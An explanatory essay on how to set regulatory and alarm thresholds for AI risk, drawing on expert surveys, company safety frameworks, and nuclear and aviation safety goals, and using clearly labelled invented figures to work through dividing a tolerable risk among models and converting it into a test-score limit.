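# How to set regulatory and alarm thresholds for AI risk

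## What regulatory and alarm thresholds do

Thresholds in AI regulation are values, chosen beforehand, at which somebody has to act. A regulatory threshold is the value at which a legal duty begins. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers take on additional duties. An alarm threshold obliges someone to investigate or prepare before a model becomes too dangerous. Google DeepMind calls its version an alert threshold. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026), the document that accompanied its new model of that name, the company reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Because an earlier model had already reached it, the company had run additional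 tests on the new one. It concluded that the new model remained below the "critical capability level", the point at which such help could lead to severe harm.

### The terms and their order

Both cases involve an indicator, which is the quantity people measure, such as operations in training, a score on a test of hacking skill, or a count of incidents. They also involve a tolerable level of risk, which is the most risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm, that a society or its regulator has decided to accept. Because nobody can measure risk directly, someone has to translate the tolerable level into a value of the indicator. That value is the limit, the point at which estimated risk equals the tolerable level. The alarm threshold sits below the limit, and the distance between them is the margin of safety, which has to cover both measurement error and the time a response takes.

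| Indicator, from low to high | Estimated risk | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below the alarm threshold | Well under the tolerable level | Routine testing |
| At the alarm threshold | Still tolerable, one margin of safety from the limit | Someone investigates and prepares safeguards, such as filters or limits on access |
| At the limit | Equal to the tolerable level | Nobody goes further without safeguards that bring the risk down |

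The row a regulatory threshold occupies in this table depends on the duty it triggers. A threshold that triggers a duty to notify the authorities or run tests belongs low on the scale. One that triggers a ban on release without safeguards can be higher, but no higher than the limit.

The two opening cases do not yet share a scale, since one counts operations and the other relies on test results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. This is not quite a limit, because a limit also needs a figure for how likely that harm is allowed to be.

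### Why draw a line beforehand

A threshold set before a model exists is harder for its developer to argue away than a judgment made once the model arrives. Judging each model as it arrives does have an advantage, because the evidence about a particular model is usually richer than a number chosen years earlier. But a developer that has just paid for an expensive model has a strong incentive to find that evidence reassuring. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues in the autumn of 2024, 166 experts, invited largely from the OECD's network of AI specialists, rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds had a mean score of 1.54, the second highest of all, and the statement that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold had a mean of 1.44.

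A fixed threshold also gives developers time to prepare. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that protection against biological or advanced cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time, so developers need to know well in advance what will trigger that work. A fixed threshold also treats developers alike, provided that different people interpret it the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. No statement in the survey drew stronger agreement from the experts than that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56).

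Thresholds provide these benefits only while they stay fixed. Google allows itself to respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level. This may be sensible recalibration, or it may be the rationalising that a threshold set in advance should prevent, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

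The main drawback of thresholds is that they impose duties all at once, although risk grows gradually. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit in Paris, likens the problem to asking how many hot days make a heatwave. Two models with nearly the same score on the indicator can face entirely different treatment, and a developer may stop just short of the threshold without making its model any safer. An arbitrary threshold does less harm when crossing it only triggers further scrutiny. The surveyed experts strongly agreed that crossing a risk threshold should lead to further scrutiny before release (1.49), but were neutral on whether it should determine the decision by strict rule (0.00).

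### Compute, capability and risk

AI thresholds use three main measures. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test and a risk estimate would be largely guesswork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm a developer's figure, and that fairly authoritative methods exist for counting compute, but Raman and colleagues write that no standardised methods exist. The disagreement is probably about what to include, such as later training of a finished model, since there is little doubt about how to count the operations in a single large training run.

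The link from compute to harm is much weaker. Models trained with more compute have so far been more capable, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a compute threshold becomes outdated. Capability also leads to harm only through the people who obtain and use a model, and the operation count does not measure anything about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists both problems and adds that different types of model use vastly different amounts of compute. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues opposed using compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable (1.20 for the statement that nobody should), but mildly favoured using it to select models for closer scrutiny (0.68). Respondents from the private sector leaned against even this screening use (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else). They may know better how poor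 a filter compute is, or they may object because they or their employers would face the scrutiny. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from Anthropic's policy of the time: the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers need a model before they can look for this ability, so the evidence arrives during training at the earliest and often close to release. If they fail to bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), the score will be too low. It is also unclear how much help counts as significant, and the same evaluation criticised Anthropic for giving most of its capability thresholds no quantitative value. Measuring this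 therefore involves a lot of judgement. For example, according to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model gave accurate and actionable information about weapons, but without enough novelty or detail at the critical stages to count as significant help to attackers with low to medium resources.

Capability is still a closer guide to harm than training compute. A model that cannot help with a weapon will not cause harm that way, however much compute went into training it. But general ability is a poor substitute for testing the specific capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system with unusual training data may be dangerous in one field and still score badly on broad benchmarks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects to capability thresholds more generally, because they mostly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances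 that make it likely or unlikely, such as which attackers are active.

A risk threshold includes those circumstances, because it states the probability and size of the harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites one from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which says that the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might be that releasing a model may not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack of a stated cost by more than a stated amount. An analyst can in principle estimate this at any time, but the estimate depends on safeguards, users and attackers that become known only late, and it is the least reliable of the three measurements. Frontier Model Forum notes that aviation regulators work from empirical data and well-understood failure modes, which AI lacks. Raman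 and colleagues expect estimates for rare catastrophes to produce a very broad plausible range and no clear line. Some participants at the Paris meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good argument for stating a tolerable risk now, since that is a decision about values and can precede the data, but it helps less with checking a particular model against the threshold.

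This suggests using risk, capabilities and compute for different purposes. A regulator would state the tolerable level of risk and work out which capabilities would bring a model up to it. Tests for those capabilities would then guide decisions about particular models, and compute would be used to choose which models to test. Schuett and colleagues found moderate support for basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.54), though private-sector respondents were again slightly against it (−0.08, compared with 0.70 among the rest). Translating risk into capabilities is difficult, as several participants in Paris complained. But Raman and colleagues observe that capability evaluations imply a tolerance for risk, so a developer that specifies only a capability has still accepted some level of risk without saying which.

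### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm occurs when a model whose risk is tolerable triggers an alarm or duty, and a missed danger occurs when a model whose risk exceeds the tolerable level triggers nothing. A participant in the public consultation that ran alongside the survey by Schuett and colleagues described both errors for compute thresholds, saying that a threshold set too low subjects too many models to scrutiny and reporting, while one set too high lets harmful models through and becomes "a decorative measure".

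Moving the line trades one error for the other. Write x for a model's value on the indicator and t for the threshold, so that a model triggers action when x is at least t. The two error rates are then

- false alarms: F(t) = P(x ≥ t, given that the risk is tolerable)
- missed dangers: M(t) = P(x < t, given that the risk is too high)

A lower t catches every model the old one caught and perhaps more, so M can only fall or stay level, and F can only rise or stay level. A higher t does the reverse. A value of t can bring both errors to zero only if every dangerous model scores above every tolerable one.

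Compute does not cleanly separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and flood evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. When a dangerous model uses less compute than a harmless one, any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous model also catches the harmless one. A good test of the harmful capability itself would score the dangerous model higher, so a threshold between the two scores would classify both correctly. Better measurement can therefore reduce missed dangers and false alarms at the same time, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

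An alarm can meet the definition of a false alarm and still be working exactly as intended. If Google DeepMind is right about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cyber alert went off for a model of tolerable risk and led to some additional testing. An alarm set below the limit must sometimes go off for tolerable models if it is to give any warning. The same error does far more harm when it halts a release or imposes a legal duty for years. Raman and colleagues, who are concerned with catastrophic harms, advise regulators to err on the side of safety and to accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for a balance between reducing risk and enabling beneficial innovation. Both positions are compatible with a wide range of thresholds until someone specifies how much harm each kind of error does.

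### Who sets thresholds now

Legislatures, regulators and developers all set thresholds. The EU wrote its compute threshold into law, and the European Commission can update it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations until it was rescinded in January 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds for their own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that all these instruments set requirements for developers as capability rises but include little about who else may obtain that capability. The experts in the survey disliked letting any one party set thresholds. Thresholds set solely by AI companies received the lowest score of all 98 statements (−1.43), and thresholds set solely by governments also scored below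 zero (−0.42), while panels that include academia, civil society and affected people scored 1.08.

The developers' thresholds owe much to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model had breached them, and to monitor how close it was to a breach. The monitoring commitment comes close to requiring an alarm as well as a limit. The companies also promised to explain how they set their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risk below them. They could choose capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the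 context of deployment as the indicator, so long as it was possible to assess whether a breach had occurred. At the close of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, as announced in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The promise to explain has been hard to keep. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2025 that there was often no clear reasoning for why a system beyond a given capability threshold would pose a significant risk. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described capability thresholds as the usual substitute for stating the likelihood and severity of harm.

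A threshold that someone could explain would be developed in a particular order. First, a society or its regulator states the tolerable level of risk, which is a value judgement even when it is expressed as a precise probability. Analysts then find the limit by estimating the value of the indicator at which a model's risk would reach that level. The next step is to set the margin, which is how far below the limit the alarm should sit. It depends on where the limit is and how badly the measurement may err. Weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed dangers may then move the alarm up or down. It makes sense to fix the legal trigger only after these steps. The trigger may have to use a cruder indicator than the alarm does, because a developer must be able to tell in advance whether the law applies. The last step is review, which has to be repeated because changes in algorithms,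 attackers and safeguards move the limit even if the tolerable level of risk stays the same.

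## Stating the tolerable level of risk and dividing it among models

A regulator cannot check a model against a rule that AI must not cause catastrophic cyberattacks, because the rule doesn't define how large an attack counts or how small a chance of one is acceptable. A more specific goal could allow all AI models together to add at most a 1 in 100 chance per year of a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. This is a system-wide goal because it covers all the models in service.

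### What a goal has to specify

The invented goal names a harm, its severity, a likelihood and a period, and changing any of them changes how strict it is. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 adds up to almost 1 in 10 over ten years. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper with the same title as the account of the Paris meeting, that a goal covering fewer kinds of harm or a shorter time should allow a lower probability, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. A period of twelve months would fit companies' business cycle. But developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a goal that counted only harm within a year of a model's release could miss the resulting harm.

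A goal must also specify whose losses count. US nuclear regulators consider people within 1 mile of a plant when assessing individual risk, and people within 50 miles when assessing societal risk. AI companies sell their services worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected system, so the invented goal counts losses anywhere.

Many regulators set separate figures for individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a country of 50 million people faces a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 residents. Each resident's yearly chance of dying in it is 1 in 500 million, which hardly anybody would notice, yet the event would be a national disaster. Most of the worst harms that people fear from AI likewise combine a low risk to each person with many deaths at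 once, so a goal for individual risk alone would not rule them out.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that a goal could count only harms that follow directly from developing, deploying or using a model. Such a goal would include attacks by criminals who use the model but exclude hardship among workers it displaces.

Criminals already do expensive damage through cyberattacks without AI, so a goal for total risk would hold AI developers responsible for that damage too. Koessler and her co-authors therefore prefer to count only the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would count it in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The amount of added risk depends on the baseline, however. If a developer may include its competitors' present and future models in the baseline, it can argue that its own model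 adds almost nothing, and every developer can then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The invented goal avoids this by measuring the risk that all models together add to a world in which none of them is in service.

### Levels in nuclear power and aviation

Great Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), works with two levels for each risk. Above the upper level the risk is unacceptable. Below the lower level it is broadly acceptable, and inspectors stop pressing for improvements. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an edition that ONR has issued for consultation, contains these figures:

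| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives ONR's two risk levels for the public per plant-year, but in ONR's own text they are one person's risk over a year. The disaster in the country of 50 million would easily pass the test for individuals. But if a single nuclear site caused it, the risk would be ten times the upper level for accidents with 100 or more deaths.

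Apart from statutory limits on radiation doses, these levels guide inspectors but do not legally bind operators. At every level of risk, operators have a legal duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a plant above the upper level may keep running only if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable step would lower the risk in the short term, and ONR then expects a plan for lowering it later. ONR also distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, and they expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it when possible.

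The levels came out of a public argument. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B power station inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did (HSE, 1988). ONR traces its targets for accidents to arguments at public inquiries and to UK policy statements on the relative risk of different activities.

US aviation instead sets its limit per flight-hour. A 1988 circular limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight-hours, according to Koessler and her co-authors. This allows more accidents as traffic grows. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year could meet the limit exactly and expect one such failure every ten years. If the fleet flew twice as much, it could expect one every five years.

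Regulators can use such small numbers because they have records to check them against. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), analysts should use a facility's own data where possible, then data from elsewhere, and expert judgement only where neither exists. AI lacks such records, so analysts mostly have to begin with expert judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

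Nuclear regulators also have little experience of the worst accidents, but their analysts can estimate the likelihood of such accidents by combining the recorded failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

ONR's approach to security is a more awkward precedent for the invented goal, which treats cyberattacks numerically. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately, and the resulting risk does not suit numerical estimation as many safety problems do. It instead judges the risk qualitatively, from the government's assessment of the threat, the target's attractiveness and vulnerability, and the possible consequences. A numerical goal may still be worth attempting for cyberattacks because cybercrime, unlike reactor sabotage, is common enough to leave some record of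 losses, although estimates based on that record are unlikely to be very precise.

### Choosing the level

Most regulators appear to have chosen their tolerable levels of risk by copying one another. They could also look at the risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits. Copying has produced wide agreement on individual risk, and many regulators use a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. An AI regulator that copied an existing limit for such accidents would have to choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

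The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave similar, lukewarm support to setting risk thresholds using expert opinion (0.63 on a scale from −2 to 2), figures from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were, understandably, neutral on using the risks people accept in everyday activities (−0.02), since drivers choose to drive and get most of the benefit, whereas victims of an AI-assisted attack have no such choice. The experts also agreed that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82), so they probably support using them only as a starting point.

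**Benefits.** If tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, a more beneficial technology should have a higher tolerable level. Maritime regulators have tried to calculate this level for shipping. They estimated the benefit to society per death in aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance may mostly help people who never pay the developer. Even with a better measure, the trade could be unfair, because the people who gain from a model may not be the people it endangers. This is a good reason to cap the risk to any individual regardless of the benefits to others, as ONR does.

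A fixed ceiling on risk ignores the cost of safeguards. A developer whose model is above the ceiling has to bring the risk down whatever the expense, while one whose model is below it has to do nothing. The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") instead requires each further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British courts have never said how large a disproportion counts as gross, but for high risks the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. If a safeguard would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test would require it only if it cost less than $1 million a year, whereas a factor of 10 would require it at up to $10 million a year.

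Critics of ALARP say that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. A ceiling is easier to enforce if somebody can estimate the risk, but that is hard to do for AI. ALARP depends less on the estimate, because an operator can often meet the duty by following what ONR calls "relevant good practice". But good practice for AI is unsettled, and the surveyed experts agreed that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13).

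Many industries combine the two, setting a ceiling on risk and applying ALARP below it. The experts favoured the same arrangement for AI, with a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a lower level below which developers need do nothing more (0.91), and ALARP in between (0.90). This design seems right to me only if the ceiling comes first, because without one a developer can always argue that the next safeguard costs too much.

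A regulator that fears missed dangers more than false alarms can allow for uncertainty by setting a lower tolerable level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers this prudent where the harm is severe or irreversible. The Dutch nuclear regulator applies a related caution by lowering the permitted probability faster than the number of deaths rises. For accidents that kill 10 × N people, the yearly probability may not exceed 1 in 100,000 divided by N², so the limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10,000,000 for 100 deaths.

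The Dutch formula expresses a dislike of large disasters, which is a value judgment. Doubt about an estimate's accuracy is a separate matter, and combining the two in one number causes confusion. Raman and colleagues advise building a margin for measurement error into the alarm. If the goal contains such a margin too, nobody can tell how cautious the whole system is. ONR wants analysts to compare its levels with realistic estimates, and warns that overly pessimistic assumptions about severe accidents can hide improvements worth making. It is cleaner to state the goal as the risk society actually accepts and to allow for measurement error when setting the alarm.

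### What people have proposed for AI

Proposals for AI tend to specify the form of a goal but not the numbers. Koessler and her co-authors offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They want companies to start experimenting with values for X and Y, and regulators to take over eventually, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. Until risk estimates improve, they think such a goal should inform decisions about a model but not determine them.

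The Berkeley recommendations by Raman and colleagues extend well beyond cyberattacks, defining intolerable risk to include severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms. A November 2024 draft dealt only with malicious use, but after workshops and comments the team added discrimination and economic disruption, because it had come to think that the most likely harms would build up gradually as AI spread through important fields. Raman and colleagues ask developers to compare each model with a suitable base case, so as to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and to map the likelihood of each outcome against its severity. However, they offer a template for others to complete, without standard severity scales or specific likelihoods, and they expressly draw no red lines.

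Chinese and Western scientists drew some red lines for AI in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One is that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. This red line does not require a probability, but it leaves out attacks in which people do part of the work and does not define how large a loss must be to count as serious.

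The expert survey gives some idea of what specialists would want from a goal. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, 111 of them from outside the OECD's network, and fewer than half took part. Every question was optional, and answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last. Respondents agreed that different kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic damage, need different risk thresholds (mean 1.22), and they rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (mean −0.67). They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be numerical (mean 0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

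These answers are weak evidence about what society would tolerate. About three-fifths of the respondents came from the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and the paper acknowledges that this omission may have suggested that they are. None of the 98 statements proposed a level of risk, so the survey supports having a ceiling but doesn't indicate where to set it.

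### Who decides

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and AI safety organisations have been deciding for themselves how much risk is tolerable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found risk analysis. Starr held that how much risk to accept depends on public values, and that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. No public body has yet set a tolerable level for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have instead adopted looser standards of their own and justified them by citing a race with China and speculative "existential" dangers. They fear that armed forces and critical infrastructure will come to depend on systems that would fail established safety engineering standards.

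Their comparison with nuclear power is informative because Starr also worked during an arms race, yet he still recommended an upper bound on risk. He set it for nuclear power at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, reasoning that people normally accept that much risk in everyday life. ONR's upper level for the public is the same.

The usual reply is that a tolerable level of risk will be too strict if it ignores benefits and rivals. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, holding one back prevents little harm and forgoes the benefits. Koessler and her co-authors accept part of this. They hold that whoever defines a threshold should always take benefits into account, and they list a competitor's likely release among the factors a company will consider when deciding about a model. But every developer can use the argument about rivals to excuse itself by pointing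 to the others.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest where AI enters a field that already has safety standards, such as defence, because there is a definite standard to weaken. For harms that AI might newly make possible, no tolerable level had been agreed, so their complaint is that the wrong people are choosing one. The reply does not answer that complaint. Benefits and the existence of rivals may well justify a higher tolerable level, but developers should put that argument to a legislature or a public inquiry rather than settle it in their own favour. ONR's procedure suggests how to keep such arguments separate from the judgement of risk. Its inspectors first judge whether an operator has reduced the risk far enough. Only then do they consider wider matters, such as government policy or the effect on other sites, which they record separately.

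### From one goal to a share for each model

A regulator that has settled on a system-wide goal still cannot apply it to a single model, because the goal limits a total. It has to give each model a share. If R is the system-wide goal and n the number of models in service, the simplest share is

r = R / n

With the invented goal of 1 in 100 a year and ten models, each model's share is 1 in 1,000 a year. If every model stays within its share, the total risk stays within the goal, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the ten risks were independent and each was 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 0.996 in 100, slightly below the goal.

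The trouble starts when the regulator writes "1 in 1,000 per model" into its rules and forgets where the number came from:

| Models in service | Total risk if each keeps a share of 1 in 1,000 | Share that keeps the total at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | up to 2 in 100 a year | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50 | up to 5 in 100 a year | 1 in 5,000 |

With twenty models, society could face twice the risk it had agreed to tolerate even if every developer complied. Aviation's figure per flight-hour and ONR's figure per site for accidents with 100 or more deaths likewise do not limit the total risk. ONR can manage this more easily because nobody may install a reactor without its licence, so it knows how many sites there are. An AI regulator would need at least a register of the models in service.

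The risks from different models also overlap, because a single flaw or criminal group may affect several models at once, as one fault can affect several facilities on a nuclear site. This overlap makes the chance of at least one attack smaller than the sum of the shares, so equal division errs on the side of caution. But it can also lead developers to undercount the risk from their own models. If criminals could carry out the same attack with either of two models, removing one would not prevent the attack. Each developer could then truthfully report that its model adds no risk, even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. The shares limit the total only if each developer counts the attacks that its model could enable in a world without the other models.

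The shares could also be unequal. A model with great benefits, or one whose risk is costly to reduce, might deserve more than a tenth of the total, provided that others receive less. ONR discourages concentrating a nuclear plant's risk in one class of accident, and says no class should contribute about a tenth or more of the overall risk. US regulators of rocket launches instead replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which left the total almost unchanged. An AI regulator could give a developer with three models a joint share of 3 in 1,000 and let it divide that share among them. The regulator would also have to define what counts as a separate model, or a developer could gain a second share by releasing a modified version under a new name.

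New models make any division unstable. When an eleventh model arrives, the equal share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100, and the ten developers that had complied may no longer do so. A regulator could avoid this by planning for twenty models and giving each 1 in 2,000, but while only ten are in service, half of the tolerable risk goes unused and developers pay for safeguards that the goal does not yet require. It could also keep a smaller reserve and recalculate the shares at fixed dates. Withdrawing an old model frees its share, but a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded copies.

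## Turning the tolerable risk into a measurable limit

In the invented example, each of ten models may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion. No test measures that chance directly. Testers can count how many hacking exercises a model solves, but someone then has to work out which score corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000. Without this step, a threshold may still be sensible, but nobody can explain why it was set at one score rather than another.

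### Reading a risk model backwards

A risk model describes the steps from an AI model's capabilities to harm, with an estimate for each step where possible. For cyberattacks, the estimates might cover how many groups try, how often they succeed with the AI model's help, and how much damage each successful attack does. Analysts normally work forwards from a test score to a yearly probability of harm, but to find the limit they work backwards from the tolerable probability to a test score.

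*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends much the same procedure. Complete risk models aren't feasible for a general-purpose technology, so the paper suggests starting with a few key scenarios. Data on near misses and small-scale harm can help set the limit, and so can sensitivity analysis, which means varying one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes.

Suppose that a hacking test is scored from 0 to 100. Suppose also that a model scoring 50 adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and that the risk rises tenfold with every 20 points. These figures are invented too. For a score s, the added risk is

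p(s) = 1/10,000 × 10^((s − 50)/20)

Setting this equal to a model's share of the tolerable risk, r, and solving for s gives

limit = 50 + 20 × log10(10,000 × r)

With ten models, r is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 70. With twenty models, r falls to 1 in 2,000 and the limit falls to about 64. A model that scores 67 would therefore be within the limit if there were ten models but over it if there were twenty.

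The method works only if risk always rises with the score. Otherwise, several scores could match the same risk. It also requires a fixed assumption about safeguards, because filters that cut the risk tenfold at every score would move the score at which risk equals the share from 70 to 90.

### How US nuclear regulators did it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on the same problem since 1979, when its advisory committee on reactor safety, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, urged it to set numerical goals. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission adopted its final policy in August 1986. The policy has two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The second is that their risk to society should be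 comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

To make "significant" measurable, the commission used a ratio of 0.1 percent. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people living within 10 miles (50 in the 1983 trial version), the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The commission judged this ratio low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. The rest of the derivation depends on that value judgement.

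Industry guidance from 2019, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications, converts the two ratios into yearly figures of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. Given those ratios, the figures imply background risks of about 5 in 10,000 for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer.

These figures are of little use to an engineer deciding whether to replace a valve. The NRC's advisers considered it impractical to rely on them alone for individual plants, so the regulator also uses figures for events at the reactor itself:

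| What the figure covers | Yearly figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 5 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 percent of the risk from other accidents |
| Fatal cancer among people within 10 miles | 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 | Read back from the figure for prompt death |
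| Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Proposed before the goals existed |

A large early release is a serious escape of radioactive material before the people nearby have had time to evacuate. In 1997 NRC staff used existing risk studies of plants to estimate how rare such releases must be to meet the prompt-death objective, and arrived at 1 in 100,000 a year. The risk of prompt death is the frequency of releases times the chance that a release kills a given person nearby. Dividing the objective of 5 in 10 million by 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 20, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 is strict enough if an average person within a mile has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release.

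An advisory committee proposed the core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 a year in 1980, six years before the final goals. One consideration was that nobody could show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than that, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events could make several systems fail together. The committee therefore wanted a separate requirement for containing a melt. The 1986 policy left the core damage figure out, but in 1990 the commission endorsed it as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The advisers paired it with a chance of at most 1 in 10 that the containment fails after a melt. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 a year, which matches the later figure for large early releases. The core damage figure therefore came from engineering judgement and was later checked against the health objectives.

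The 1986 policy also proposed a figure that failed that check. It said a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but didn't define "large". In 1990 the commission still believed that this guideline was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. Its staff then analyzed it and reported in 1993 that, at that frequency, any definition of a large release would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives. The commission let them abandon the work.

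Even a properly derived figure can turn out to be far too strict. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, points to accident studies published after the 2011 disaster in Japan. For one of the plants studied, the most serious anticipated release carried a risk of early death of only about 1.5 in a million. If such releases happened once in 100,000 years, the risk would be about 33,000 times lower than the health objective allows. A limit derived from a pessimistic risk model stays too strict until somebody repeats the derivation. The reactor-level figures do serve other purposes, however. The 1986 policy noted that severe core damage can erode public confidence in nuclear power even if it harms nobody outside the plant.

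The NRC does not treat any of these numbers as a strict rule. In 1990 the commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. Under the 1997 proposal, the operator of a plant above the figure for large early releases could still change the plant's licensed design, but was expected to propose only changes that reduced the frequency of releases or left it unchanged. In 2000 the NRC told its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, but it never issued the revised text.

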